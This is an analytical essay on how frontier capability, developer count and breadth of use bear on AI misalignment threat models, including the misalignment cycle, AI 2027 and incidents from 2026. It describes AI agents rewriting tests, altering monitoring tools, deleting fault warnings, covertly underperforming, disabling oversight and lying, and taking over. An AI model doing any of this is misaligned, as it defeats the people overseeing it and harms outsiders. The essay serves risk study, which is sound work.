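# Frontier capability, number of developers and breadth of use in arguments about AI misalignment

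## Three quantities that arguments about AI risk run together

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. How dangerous this could become depends on the systems and the world around them, so arguments about misalignment nearly always rest on some claim about the state of AI. The claim may be that the best systems have become very capable, that many organisations can now build them, or that firms and the public have come to rely on them. Writers often use the word "diffusion" for all three.

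In 2026 these three quantities did not move together. The leading laboratories used systems internally that they had not released. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, stayed a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put their average lag early in the year at four months, and in December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted 93 days for the best of them. The share of US firms using AI rose gradually from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

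The claim that "AI is spreading quickly", or slowly, could refer to frontier capability, the number of developers or breadth of use. The difference matters because some accounts of how misaligned AI could do harm require millions of users, while others require no users outside one company.

### Misalignment, threat models and loss of control

Suppose a company tells an AI agent (a system that works through a task by itself over many steps) to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, which nobody wanted. This case is trivial, but people worry that training could similarly give a more capable system an aim that its developers did not choose and cannot easily see, and that the system would pursue that aim skilfully.

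Misalignment differs from misuse, in which the system does what its user wants and the user wants something harmful. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that a common way of sorting AI risks, into misuse and accidents with misalignment among the accidents, neglects structural risks, which grow out of social conditions such as a race between developers. Misalignment is also hard to define when a system's user and developer want different things. A chatbot that refuses a user's request on its developer's instructions acts against the user's intentions but carries out the developer's. Serious accounts of danger mostly avoid this difficulty, since they concern aims that neither would accept.

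Loss of control means that people are unable, temporarily or permanently, to direct or stop an AI system. A system can be misaligned without any loss of control. For example, an engineer might notice that an agent has rewritten tests, halt it and restore the files. People can also lose control of a system that is not misaligned, if someone builds a program to spread by itself and it does so beyond anyone's power to recall it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this distinction in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where their case on safety rests mainly on the claim that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment. Others doubt that this will hold as systems improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, list evading human control among the dangerous abilities that future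 models could have, along with designing biological weapons.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, with the conditions that each step needs. The term comes from computer security. A short one might run as follows:

1. A laboratory trains a system that has an unintended aim. For this, the training must produce such an aim and the laboratory's tests must miss it.
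2. The laboratory sets the system to work on its own software, which requires staff who trust it enough to give it access.
3. The system alters the tools that monitor it. It needs the skill to do so and a weakness in the laboratory's security.
4. Staff discover what has happened and cannot shut the system down, perhaps because copies are running on machines they do not know about.

Setting the story out in four steps lets a sceptic challenge a particular one. If the laboratory's security has no such weakness, this story fails, although another may survive. Setting it out this way also shows that the story depends on a capable system and an employer that trusts it, and that it would go the same way if the laboratory had no customers.

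### What each quantity is, and what people mistake it for

**Frontier capability** is what the most capable system at the leading developer can do, whether or not the developer has released it. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, meaning a technical score such as its error in predicting the next word, from its capabilities, meaning the real-world problems it can solve. They write that performance improves continuously, while a capability such as writing working code may emerge abruptly and is harder to predict.

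People tend to confuse frontier capability with release, since most of them learn about it from rankings of public models. These rankings give only a lower bound, because the best public model shows what at least one laboratory could do some time ago, before it finished testing and decided to sell. Developers also use their own systems internally, and the difference between the best internal system and the best public one is the internal-public gap. Release also takes several forms. A developer can offer a system to a few vetted customers, sell access to the public while keeping the parameters on its own computers, or publish the parameters for anyone to take. In November 2026, OpenAI offered its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to customers it had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Restricting the model, which had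 found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, limited who could use this capability but did not reduce it.

**The number of developers** is the count of organisations that have built systems comparable to the frontier. Growth in that count is proliferation among developers. The count is easily confused with the number of people who hold a copy of a model. If one company publishes the parameters of a strong model and a million people download it, there are a million copies but still one developer. People with copies can run the model, retrain it for their own purposes and strip out its safeguards, but they have not gained the staff, chips and know-how to build its successor. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use "proliferation" both for reproducing a capability and for receiving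 the parameters from someone else, and they stress that publishing parameters is irreversible. For certain harms, having a copy is enough. But a threat model in which rival laboratories cut their safety testing short for fear of one another requires rivals that can build comparable systems themselves.

Anyone counting developers also has to specify a level of capability. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The number of groups that could afford to reach that fixed level must have grown enormously, but the number near the frontier need not have changed, because the same falling costs let the richest developers push further ahead. Some threat models depend on how many developers can reach a fixed level, such as the skill needed to break into a hospital's network, while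 others depend on a close contest at the frontier.

The lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. It is a separate measure, because a lag of three months is possible whether there is one follower or twenty.

**Breadth of use**, or adoption, is how many firms and people use AI. The usual mistake is to count everyone who has access to it. Hundreds of millions of people had access to ChatGPT when OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used these models on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, even though they were then its most advanced feature. They compare this with the early internet, when the price of a computer and a dial-up line held people back for years and gave them time to learn. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once,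 and people take it up slowly afterwards.

A working system can take a long time to come into use. Medical AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and doctor training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Even a correct count of users doesn't measure depth of use, which is how much people rely on AI. Depth ranges from asking an occasional question to handing over decisions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, found that 69% of firms used AI and that the executives themselves averaged an hour and a half with it a week. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a survey showing that most American doctors use AI includes those who use it to transcribe dictated notes, while about 12% asked it for a second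 opinion on a diagnosis. A threat model in which people stop checking what machines decide depends on depth at least as much as on breadth.

### Two literatures behind one word

"Diffusion" is an older term in sociology and economics for the spread of a new practice or technology through a society. Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their framework from this tradition and also credit Jeffrey Ding, who studies how the gap between inventing a technology and spreading its use affects competition between states. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their work, describes four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as a new way of training models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion comes last and covers the changes in working processes, organisations, laws and norms that let the product make a difference. Narayanan's slides,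 *AI as Normal Technology*, group the stages slightly differently, with both early adoption and later adaptation under diffusion. So the word has a narrow and a wide sense even within this tradition, and a writer who calls diffusion slow may mean that few people use AI or that many use it but their workplaces have not changed.

The other literature, in AI policy, is about who can obtain or build the technology. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of research posts, defines diffusion as the spread of artifacts (trained models, datasets, algorithms and code) among different actors. Artifacts can spread through open publication, replication, theft and leaks, so a government that steals a model contributes to diffusion even if it never uses the model. The definition does not cover use by customers, such as a bank giving every employee a chatbot.

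Pilz and colleagues mean something different by diffusion than Narayanan and Kapoor do. When Pilz and colleagues write that "Capabilities diffuse over time", they mean that the cost of training a model to a given level falls, so more organisations can do it. That could happen even if nobody used AI for anything. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that putting a product in front of hundreds of millions of people does not show that those people use it, or for what. This could be true even if everybody had an account.

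The confusion is worse in forecasts of speed. Narayanan expects the transformative effects of AI to unfold over decades. Heim and Pilz expect that many poorer groups will usually be able to reproduce a new capability soon after a leading developer reaches it. These forecasts are compatible, since organisations could learn to build a system in months and society could still take thirty years to reorganise itself around it. They seem to contradict each other when both are read as forecasts about "AI diffusion".

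There is also a substantive dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", so they want attention on the deployment stage. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as the main rival to their view, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a research laboratory. The disagreement is partly about whether a laboratory that uses a system for its own research has "deployed" it. If it has, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is also true of *AI 2027*, and slow uptake among hospitals and banks gives no protection against that scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor separate their economic case from their safety case more carefully than some who cite them. The economic case is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion, while the safety case is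 mainly about control, and they say explicitly that a reader can accept either without the other.

### Three imaginary worlds

In practice the three quantities often rise together, which makes it hard to see that they are separate. Some invented cases pull them apart.

| World | What the best system can do | Developers with a comparable system | People who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | Most of the work of its own researchers | 1 | A few hundred, all staff |
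| Crowded field | Most of the work of a researcher | 30 | A few thousand, mostly specialists |
| Single supplier | Answer questions and draft letters | 1 | 1 billion |

In the world with a single supplier, an economist measuring adoption would report wide diffusion, while a policy analyst counting the organisations able to build the system would report none. In the crowded field, the analyst would report wide diffusion and the economist none, because thirty organisations could build a system that does a researcher's work, but shops, schools and tax offices would run as they always had. A treaty to limit development would need thirty signatures in the crowded field and one in either of the other worlds.

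The closed laboratory is the hardest of the three to see from outside. A survey of every other firm in the country would find no AI in use, and a ranking of public models would be empty. Yet the short threat model above, which involves an unintended aim and altered monitoring tools, could still happen in full there.

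## How to find out which quantity a scenario needs

The scenario in which the laboratory system altered its monitoring tools could happen with one developer and no customers, so it needs neither many developers nor wide use. A reader can check any other scenario the same way, by removing one quantity and seeing whether the scenario could still happen. Testing a whole scenario at once tends to give vague answers, so it is easier to break it into steps first.

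### The procedure

Most accounts of harm from misaligned AI fit a chain of four links:

1. A system acquires an unintended aim.
2. It gains an opportunity to act on that aim, because someone gives it access or because it gets access by itself.
3. It acts, and nobody stops it in time.
4. People do not reverse the harm.

Each link in a scenario needs its own argument. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe routes to catastrophe as chains and warn that evidence for one link does not automatically support the others. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. These tests are evidence about how a model might act, but they show little about whether a hospital would give such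 a model access to anything, or whether the staff could undo the damage.

The method is to go through the links in order, judging each as if the earlier ones had held, while keeping two of the quantities at the levels the scenario assumes and setting the third near zero. Near-zero frontier capability means that the best system can answer questions and draft letters but cannot carry out a plan. The number of developers cannot go below one, since without a developer there is no system. Near-zero breadth of use means that only the developer's staff use the system, or a single customer if the link presupposes one.

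The next step is to record what happened to the link. If it fails, the quantity is required. If it still holds but is less likely, the quantity raises the likelihood. If nothing changes, the quantity has no bearing, and if the link is more likely, the quantity lowers the risk. The chain fails if any link fails, so a scenario needs every quantity that at least one of its links needs. If a quantity makes one link more likely and another less likely, this procedure alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

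Setting breadth near zero while capability stays high is artificial, since a developer that lost its customers would soon lack the money for better systems. But the test is meant to show what the scenario depends on, not how the quantities affect one another. A failed test also rules out only one chain of events, so a scenario in which companies give a system access needs a separate test from one in which the system breaks in.

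### An invented scenario

Several companies sell AI agents that plan repairs for electricity networks. The maker of the most popular agent rewarded it in training for keeping reported outages low, and it has learned to keep the reports low regardless of the cables' condition. The companies undercut one another on price. Within four years, most network operators have bought the popular agent, given it control of their repair schedules and fault logs, and laid off their own planners. The agent postpones expensive repairs and deletes warnings from the logs. A hard winter brings down much of the grid, and the operators have nobody left who can plan the repairs without the agent.

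| Link | Frontier capability | Number of developers | Breadth of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires the aim | Raises the likelihood | No bearing | No bearing |
| Gains the opportunity | Required | Raises the likelihood | Required |
| Acts without anyone stopping it | Required | No bearing | Lowers the risk |
| People do not reverse the harm | No bearing | Lowers the risk | Required |

Weak systems can acquire unintended aims too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The same report cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find behaviour that the training rewards by mistake, so capability makes unintended aims more likely.

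Operators would only give their schedules to an agent that could plan, and the agent needs customers to have any schedules to control. Price competition speeds up the sale, but a single supplier could also have sold to everyone. Hiding the faults takes some skill, since the agent has to work out which log entries would give it away. Wide use makes this harder, because each additional operator has engineers who might look at a cable and notice that the log is wrong.

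Breadth matters again in the last link. If just one operator had bought the agent, its neighbours could have lent it planners. Rival developers help with recovery if their agents do not have the same fault. Capability does not matter here, because the harm lasts only as long as there are too few planners, and the agent does not need to resist anyone.

So this scenario needs wide use and a moderate level of capability, perhaps well short of the frontier, but not several developers. The relevant evidence would be the share of network operators that have handed repair planning over to AI and whether they still have people who can do it. A national survey of AI adoption would be less useful because it would mostly count firms that use AI for other tasks, such as writing emails.

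### Two ways to go wrong

Leaving out a link can change which quantity a scenario seems to need. If the grid story ended where the agent deletes the warnings, one operator would be enough, and wide use would appear only to multiply the damage. The story needs most of the country's operators largely because of the link about recovery.

The summary of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave two key requirements for commonly discussed scenarios, that systems have abilities that could undermine control and that they use them. The 2026 edition adds a deployment environment that gives a system the access and opportunity to cause harm. Someone working from the shorter list would ask about capability and aims but not about who gives the system access to anything important, which often depends on breadth of use.

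In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control, or could get them unaided. A catalyst, which may be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, then sets off the harm, so they expect some danger to remain even if someone solved alignment. An experiment that produces a misaligned model has produced a catalyst, but showing that the vulnerability exists takes separate evidence.

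The other mistake is to treat something that speeds up a scenario as something the scenario needs. Price competition got the grid operators to buy within four years. With one supplier it might have taken ten, and everything else could have gone the same way. But if a regulator is going to compare the fault logs with the actual cables in the sixth year, the ten-year version fails, and competition is necessary for a disaster to happen before the inspection. A writer who calls something necessary for an outcome should therefore say by when the outcome has to happen.

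The "production web", a story by Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, is a harder case. Companies in it adopt AI management software, the more automated ones outcompete the others, and in the end a group of fully automated companies trade among themselves and use up resources that people need to live. Critch and Russell summarise it in four steps:

1. AI technology proliferated while it was useful to its users.
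2. Competition led institutions to hand control to AI gradually.
3. People could not agree on when to slow down or stop.
4. The automated companies had no incentive to protect human well-being and became harmful.

In this summary, "proliferated" means both that various technology companies build the software and that firms in nearly every industry use it. If a single developer sold the same software to everybody, the firms using it would still have to automate or go under. The scenario therefore needs wide use and competition among the users, and competition among developers at most speeds it up.

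### How risk grows with each quantity

The four results do not show how much a quantity matters. Three simple forms cover many cases, and every number in them is invented.

In a scenario with one developer, the risk depends on whether the capability of its best system, C, exceeds C*, the level at which that system could get past the laboratory's safeguards. The risk from this scenario is close to zero while C is below C* and jumps to some higher value, say 5%, once C passes it. If capability means the longest task, in working days, that a system can finish, and C* is 30 days, then an improvement from 5 days to 25 leaves the risk close to zero, while an improvement from 25 to 35 raises it to 5%. A steep trend in capability is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has an idea of where the threshold lies. Rankings of public models are even weaker evidence, because the best public model could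 be at 25 days while an internal one is at 35.

A real threshold would be blurred, and better monitoring would raise it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

With several developers, let p be the chance that any one of them has a serious failure over some period, say ten years, and let n be the number of developers. Each avoids failure with probability 1 − p. If their failures are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

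1 − (1 − p)^n.

Failures may have a common cause, such as a flawed training method that every laboratory has copied. If half of p comes from common causes, there is a 1% chance of a fault that affects every developer and a 1% chance for each developer of a fault of its own. With ten developers, the chance of at least one failure is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.99^10, or about 10.5%.

| Developers (n) | Chance of at least one failure, p = 2%, all independent | Same, with half of p shared by all |
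|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 45.5% | 26.8% |

If all of p came from shared causes, the chance that at least one developer fails would be 2% for any number of developers. This does not make shared causes safer than independent ones. With ten developers, about 0.2 fail on average in both cases, but a shared cause makes several laboratories fail at once, leaving none able to help the others.

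In this form, the risk is still 2% with one developer. More developers make the scenario more likely but are not necessary for it. The risk is zero at n = 1 only if the chain itself includes rivalry, for example a laboratory that skips tests because a competitor is about to release. The formula also holds p constant as n grows, though competition could well raise p.

When p is small, the result is close to n times p (20% for ten developers, against the exact 18.3%). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use this proportional version for misuse in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They write that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to make one, for which they give one estimate of 30,000, and that AI assistants could multiply that number. Proportionality can hold only while the total chance is small. Their n counts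 people, most of whom have never developed an AI system. Before using the formula, a reader has to decide who could cause the failure. If having a copy of a model is enough, n is the number of people with copies.

Some harm grows in proportion to use. If a system wrongly rejects one benefit claim in a thousand, it makes 1,000 wrongful rejections over a million claims and 10,000 over ten million, and halving its use halves the harm. Counts of users are good evidence for this kind of harm.

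Other harm depends on s, the share of a society's critical functions that people have handed over to AI. Below some point s*, people can take these functions back. Above it, they no longer have the staff, skills or records to do so. If s* is 60%, a rise from 55% to 65% is irreversible, while a larger rise from 20% to 50% is not. The share of firms that use AI is a poor guide to s, because it could be 90% while s was only 5% if most firms used AI for minor tasks.

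### When capability and breadth replace each other

So far C* has been held fixed as use widens, but it would probably change, because a system that already runs payments and power stations has less left to seize than one that starts in a laboratory with nothing. Stix and colleagues allow for both cases by including systems that already have access and systems that could acquire it.

Suppose that, on an invented scale, a system needs a capability of C* = 100 − 80s to be dangerous, where s is the share of critical functions handed over. It then needs 100 if nothing has been handed over and 60 if half of the functions have. A system at 70 becomes dangerous once s passes 37.5%, a system at 100 is dangerous even when s is zero, and a system below 20 is not dangerous at any level of use.

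Wide use is required at a capability of 70 but not at 100. Because the procedure's answer depends on the level at which the tester held capability fixed, the record has to include that level, as in "requires breadth while capability is below 100". Two people can disagree about whether adoption matters and both reason correctly, because one has a vastly superhuman system in mind and the other a mediocre one. Their disagreement is about how capable systems will be when the danger arises. The formula assumes, but does not show, that a takeover from inside a laboratory needs more capability than one from a widely used system.

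Risk can also rise in a year when no laboratory makes any progress on capability. If the best system stays at 70 and s rises from 30% to 40%, C* falls from 76 to 68. The best system now exceeds C*, so the scenario becomes possible.

### What earlier classifications track

Several authors have sorted AI risk scenarios before, mostly for other purposes. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven stories in which AI systems with undesirable goals come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. The stories differ in whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what goals the systems pursue.

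The speed variable covers how fast frontier capability changes, but not the level of capability a takeover needs. The variable of one system or many counts the AI systems that end up in charge, not the developers, and a single developer could run thousands of systems. In one of the seven stories, many systems work across the economy until one gets far enough ahead to defeat the rest, so the story is classed under one system even though it starts with many.

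Breadth of use is not among the three, although it differs a great deal between the stories. In the classic story, a system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In the five where progress is gradual, including two based on Paul Christiano's 2019 account, AI spreads through the economy first. None of the seven stories therefore combines gradual progress with narrow use, such as inside a laboratory with hardly any users.

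Critch and Russell sort AI risks by accountability, using a decision tree modelled on the fault trees of safety engineers. Its questions are, in order, whether a unified group created the technology, whether the creators expected a major impact, whether they expected harm and whether they intended it. The first question is close to asking how many developers there are. But a company with a billion customers lands on the same branch as a laboratory with none, and the tree leaves out capability. Critch and Russell note that a classification can cover every case without being useful, and give the example of sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

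Hendrycks and colleagues sort AI risks by cause into malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. A race needs at least two rivals, but the other categories don't specify frontier capability, the number of developers or breadth of use. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of published risks, records who or what causes each risk and whether it is caused on purpose. These labels don't specify the three quantities either.

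*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what the procedure needs, because it deliberately varies the conditions of a scenario. Its loss-of-control scenarios differ in whether the harm is tangible, whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and "how concentrated the deployment or access of the capability is". The last condition merges the number of developers with breadth of use. Thirty laboratories without customers and one supplier with a billion users could both count as concentrated or as diffuse, depending on whether one looks at access or deployment. In the paper's pilot, the demands on governments differed about as much between scenarios of the same class as between scenarios of different classes. That would favour testing scenarios one at a time, though the pilot rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities,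 each at most twice.

Stix and colleagues classify the outcomes of 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. They use economic impact as a stand-in for both. Persistence is useful for judging the link about recovery, but the classification does not use any of the three quantities. Stix and colleagues also leave out the gradual disempowerment of humanity, where breadth of use would matter most, because it is too uncertain for their method.

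Breadth does define the passive category when loss of control is split into active and passive kinds. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes passive loss of control as people delegating important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or strong trust in it, and active loss of control as systems behaving in ways that get around human oversight or oppose it. Wide use can also matter for the active kind. In the grid scenario, an agent that deletes fault warnings is getting around oversight, and the scenario still needs most of the country's operators to have bought that agent.

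## Scenarios that need only one capable developer

Several published accounts of loss of control take place almost entirely inside one company, where an AI system works on its own successors. Using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems is called AI R&D automation. Its end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and builds its successor without human help. If these accounts are right, a misaligned system could become dangerous before the public had ever used it, and adoption figures would not reveal the danger in advance.

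### The misalignment cycle

The most detailed recent account comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Its researchers Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use the word "handoff" for the gradual transfer of research work from staff to AI agents. They fear that it could start a "misalignment cycle", which runs roughly like this:

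1. A company trains an agent with an unintended aim, and its tests do not reveal the aim.
2. The company lets the agent do research, then check the work of other agents, and eventually decide what to research and what to release.
3. The agent influences the training of the next system, or sabotages the tests that would show something wrong with it.
4. The next system is more capable and also misaligned, and the company puts it to work in the same way.
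5. After some rounds, people lose control of a system inside the company, or the company releases one with too few safeguards.

Steps 1 to 4 need no users outside the company, and step 5 needs them only if the harm comes through release. No step needs a second developer, although Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to speed up the handover of work.

They use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain the pressure to hand over work. If agents make 80% of a company's research work ten times faster and people do the other 20% at the old pace, the research runs 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, times faster overall. If agents speed up another 15% of the work by the same factor, it runs about 6.9 times faster. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the last human tasks are the most tempting to automate. Anthropic has reported that sessions with its Claude models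 spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

The evidence for the steps is uneven. For undetected aims, Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent case in which standard tests could not tell ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. For the handover of work, they report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic as of November 2026, and that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the companies.

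Pistillo and colleagues make a weaker case that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and release decisions to AI. They infer this from the fact that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But an agent "leads" work when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Later in the same report, they write that the most consequential decisions remain under human control.

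There is least evidence for the step in which an agent interferes with its successor. OpenAI has reported that agents covertly underperformed on safety research tasks, which is close to the behaviour this step requires. Pistillo and colleagues cite no case of an agent changing its successor's goals.

It is also unclear whether misalignment would pass from one generation to the next. Pistillo and colleagues say that companies have no reliable method for giving a model the aims they want. A misaligned agent trying to pass on its aim would have the same problem, and its successor might end up with a different one. But the cycle doesn't require the aim to be copied exactly. If an agent only slows down alignment research or corrupts some training data, its successor could still develop a different unintended aim, which might be just as bad for people.

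Each generation also gives the company another chance to notice the problem. If it has a 20% chance of catching the problem each time, the probability that the problem goes unnoticed is 0.8^5, or 33%, through five generations and about 1% through twenty. If the chance of catching it starts at 20% but halves with every generation, because the systems get better at hiding, that probability is 66% through five generations and never falls below 65%. The danger of the cycle therefore depends a great deal on whether detection keeps up with capability. Pistillo and colleagues think that detection is falling behind, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

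They also say that the risk does not depend on full recursive self-improvement. An agent that does a third of the research might already have enough access to interfere with the rest, though more people would be around to notice.

### *AI 2027* and the limits outside the laboratory

*AI 2027* describes a similar loop. In late 2027, a system named Agent-4 fully automates research at the leading company and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, Agent-5 is a superintelligence, and company and government leaders defer to it. In 2030, one of its descendants kills off humanity. As research speeds up, only the company and a few senior officials know what is happening, and the public uses systems that are months behind.

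The steps up to Agent-5 need no outside users. The next step needs a handful of very powerful people to trust the system, which is a kind of use that a survey of firms would not detect. Only the last step involves the wider world.

A common objection to this last step is that even a system brilliant at research needs chips, electricity, factories and people's cooperation to do anything outside the laboratory. Power stations take years to build, and better software at one company does not speed up clinical trials or court cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow economic change relies on such barriers. If they are right, people could have many years to respond between the development of a superintelligence in a laboratory and a catastrophe.

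The objection is strong against a scenario in which disaster follows within weeks. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, which leaves more than two years between Agent-5 and the disaster. Officials in that scenario also defer to the system throughout, and institutions slow a system down only while the people in them are willing to resist it.

Computing hardware also limits the research. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading researchers that if all the world's most brilliant people worked at one AI company with a hundredth of its current computing power, progress would probably be slower than it is now. AI companies get their chips from outside, so a company's agents might make fast progress on software and then have to wait for hardware. This could delay every step of the loop, including the early ones.

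### Takeover after release

The group behind *AI 2027* also has a secondary blog, AI Futures Notes. An unpolished post there from about the end of June 2026, *Beware delaying public deployment*, gives public release a larger role. It describes a two-stage loop in which a company uses an AI internally to develop a more capable one, then releases the more capable one to the public. If the released system wants to take over and can, it does. Otherwise the company uses it internally to develop the next one.

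In this version the takeover needs outside users, because it happens after release. But the author thinks release is a bad point to intervene, since the released system gets its aims from the internal one that automated the research. A system capable of taking over might fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competition and the system's usefulness would push the company towards release anyway. The system could also escape, or someone could steal it.

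| Scenario | Steps that happen inside the developer | Steps that need people outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment cycle | Agents take over research, influence the training and testing of successors, and may cause the harm from there | Only harm that comes through release |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-4 automates research and builds Agent-5 | Leaders defer to Agent-5, and its descendant later acts in the world |
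| AI Futures Notes | Internal use fixes the aims of the next system | Release gives that system the occasion to take over |

The author also claims, without arguing for it, that a system needs more capability to take over from internal use alone than it does after release. The invented formula in the previous section was based on the same assumption. The claim is plausible because a released system would have more people it could persuade and more machines within reach. However, an internal agent may have access to the training process, the company's code and large amounts of computing power, which no customer's copy has. Pistillo and colleagues emphasise this insider position.

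A commenter on the post guessed that internal systems pose a much greater risk of takeover than released ones. This could be true even if a takeover needs less capability after release, because the internal system is more capable. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a takeover needs a capability of 100 from inside the company and 80 after release. If the internal system is 25 points ahead of the public one, it reaches 100 when the public one is at 75, so internal use becomes dangerous first. If it is only 10 points ahead, the public system reaches 80 when the internal one is at 90, so release becomes dangerous first. Internal use becomes dangerous first whenever the gap between the two systems is larger than the difference between the two thresholds.

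The author advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Delay widens the gap between the systems the company uses internally and those available to the public, so the public and the government learn later what the systems can do, and power becomes more concentrated in the company. Earlier release also lets outside researchers study the systems and use them for safety work. In a footnote, the author goes further and suggests that companies should release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research themselves. The author thinks limited release to a few partners would miss most of these benefits.

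Release also has serious drawbacks, most of which the author lists. It helps people who want to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also lets other developers use the model in their own research or train on its outputs, which shortens the time until more dangerous systems exist. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback. Internal use may also be a good way for a company to learn whether its model is aligned, although the author would prefer to start in a setting with lower stakes than AI research. Delaying release might also delay development. The author is "far from confident" about the conclusion, which seems right, since the argument compares several risks that nobody has measured.

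### Why testing before release is not enough

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a related argument about safety testing. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves. At the time, the main developers' safety policies concentrated on testing models before release, much as car makers crash-test cars. Testing before release works well when the danger is to the customer, and it would also work for AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption.

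METR argues that a powerful model can harm people who never use it, in ways that testing before release does not catch:

- Someone can steal the model from the company's computers, whether or not the company ever meant to sell it.
- Employees can misuse it in secret.
- The model can pursue an unintended aim during training or internal use, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company.

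Theft is a particularly awkward case because the risk lasts as long as the company keeps the trained parameters. Taking a model off the market or no longer using it ends the risk from customers or staff, but not the risk of theft. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where the law requires security long before anyone has a product.

METR still considered testing before release necessary, but it also asked developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, monitor their own agents and tell the public how they make these decisions. This differs from the advice in AI Futures Notes, because a company could follow METR's recommendations and still keep a model internal for a year.

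Rules that apply at release have the same weakness as tests at release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model, and AI Futures Notes lists it among the policies that could widen the gap between internal and public models. Pistillo and colleagues add that developers' reports cover one model at a time, when it goes public, and leave out how the company organises its research.

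METR has since tried assessing companies between model releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but not highly robust ones.

### Incidents in 2026

Several AI systems did affect outsiders in 2026 without any customer being involved. Pistillo and colleagues cite eleven reports on these incidents and say that all of them began in internal deployment, a term that they stretch to include companies' own tests. The main ones are:

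- **OpenAI and Hugging Face, 11–13 July.** During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated with a researcher from another safety group, Redwood Research. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), it counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Pistillo and colleagues do not say whether the model was already public.
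- **Anthropic, disclosed on 30 July.** Claude models breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Three models were involved. Anthropic had published safety reports on two of them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, by June, and the other was internal.
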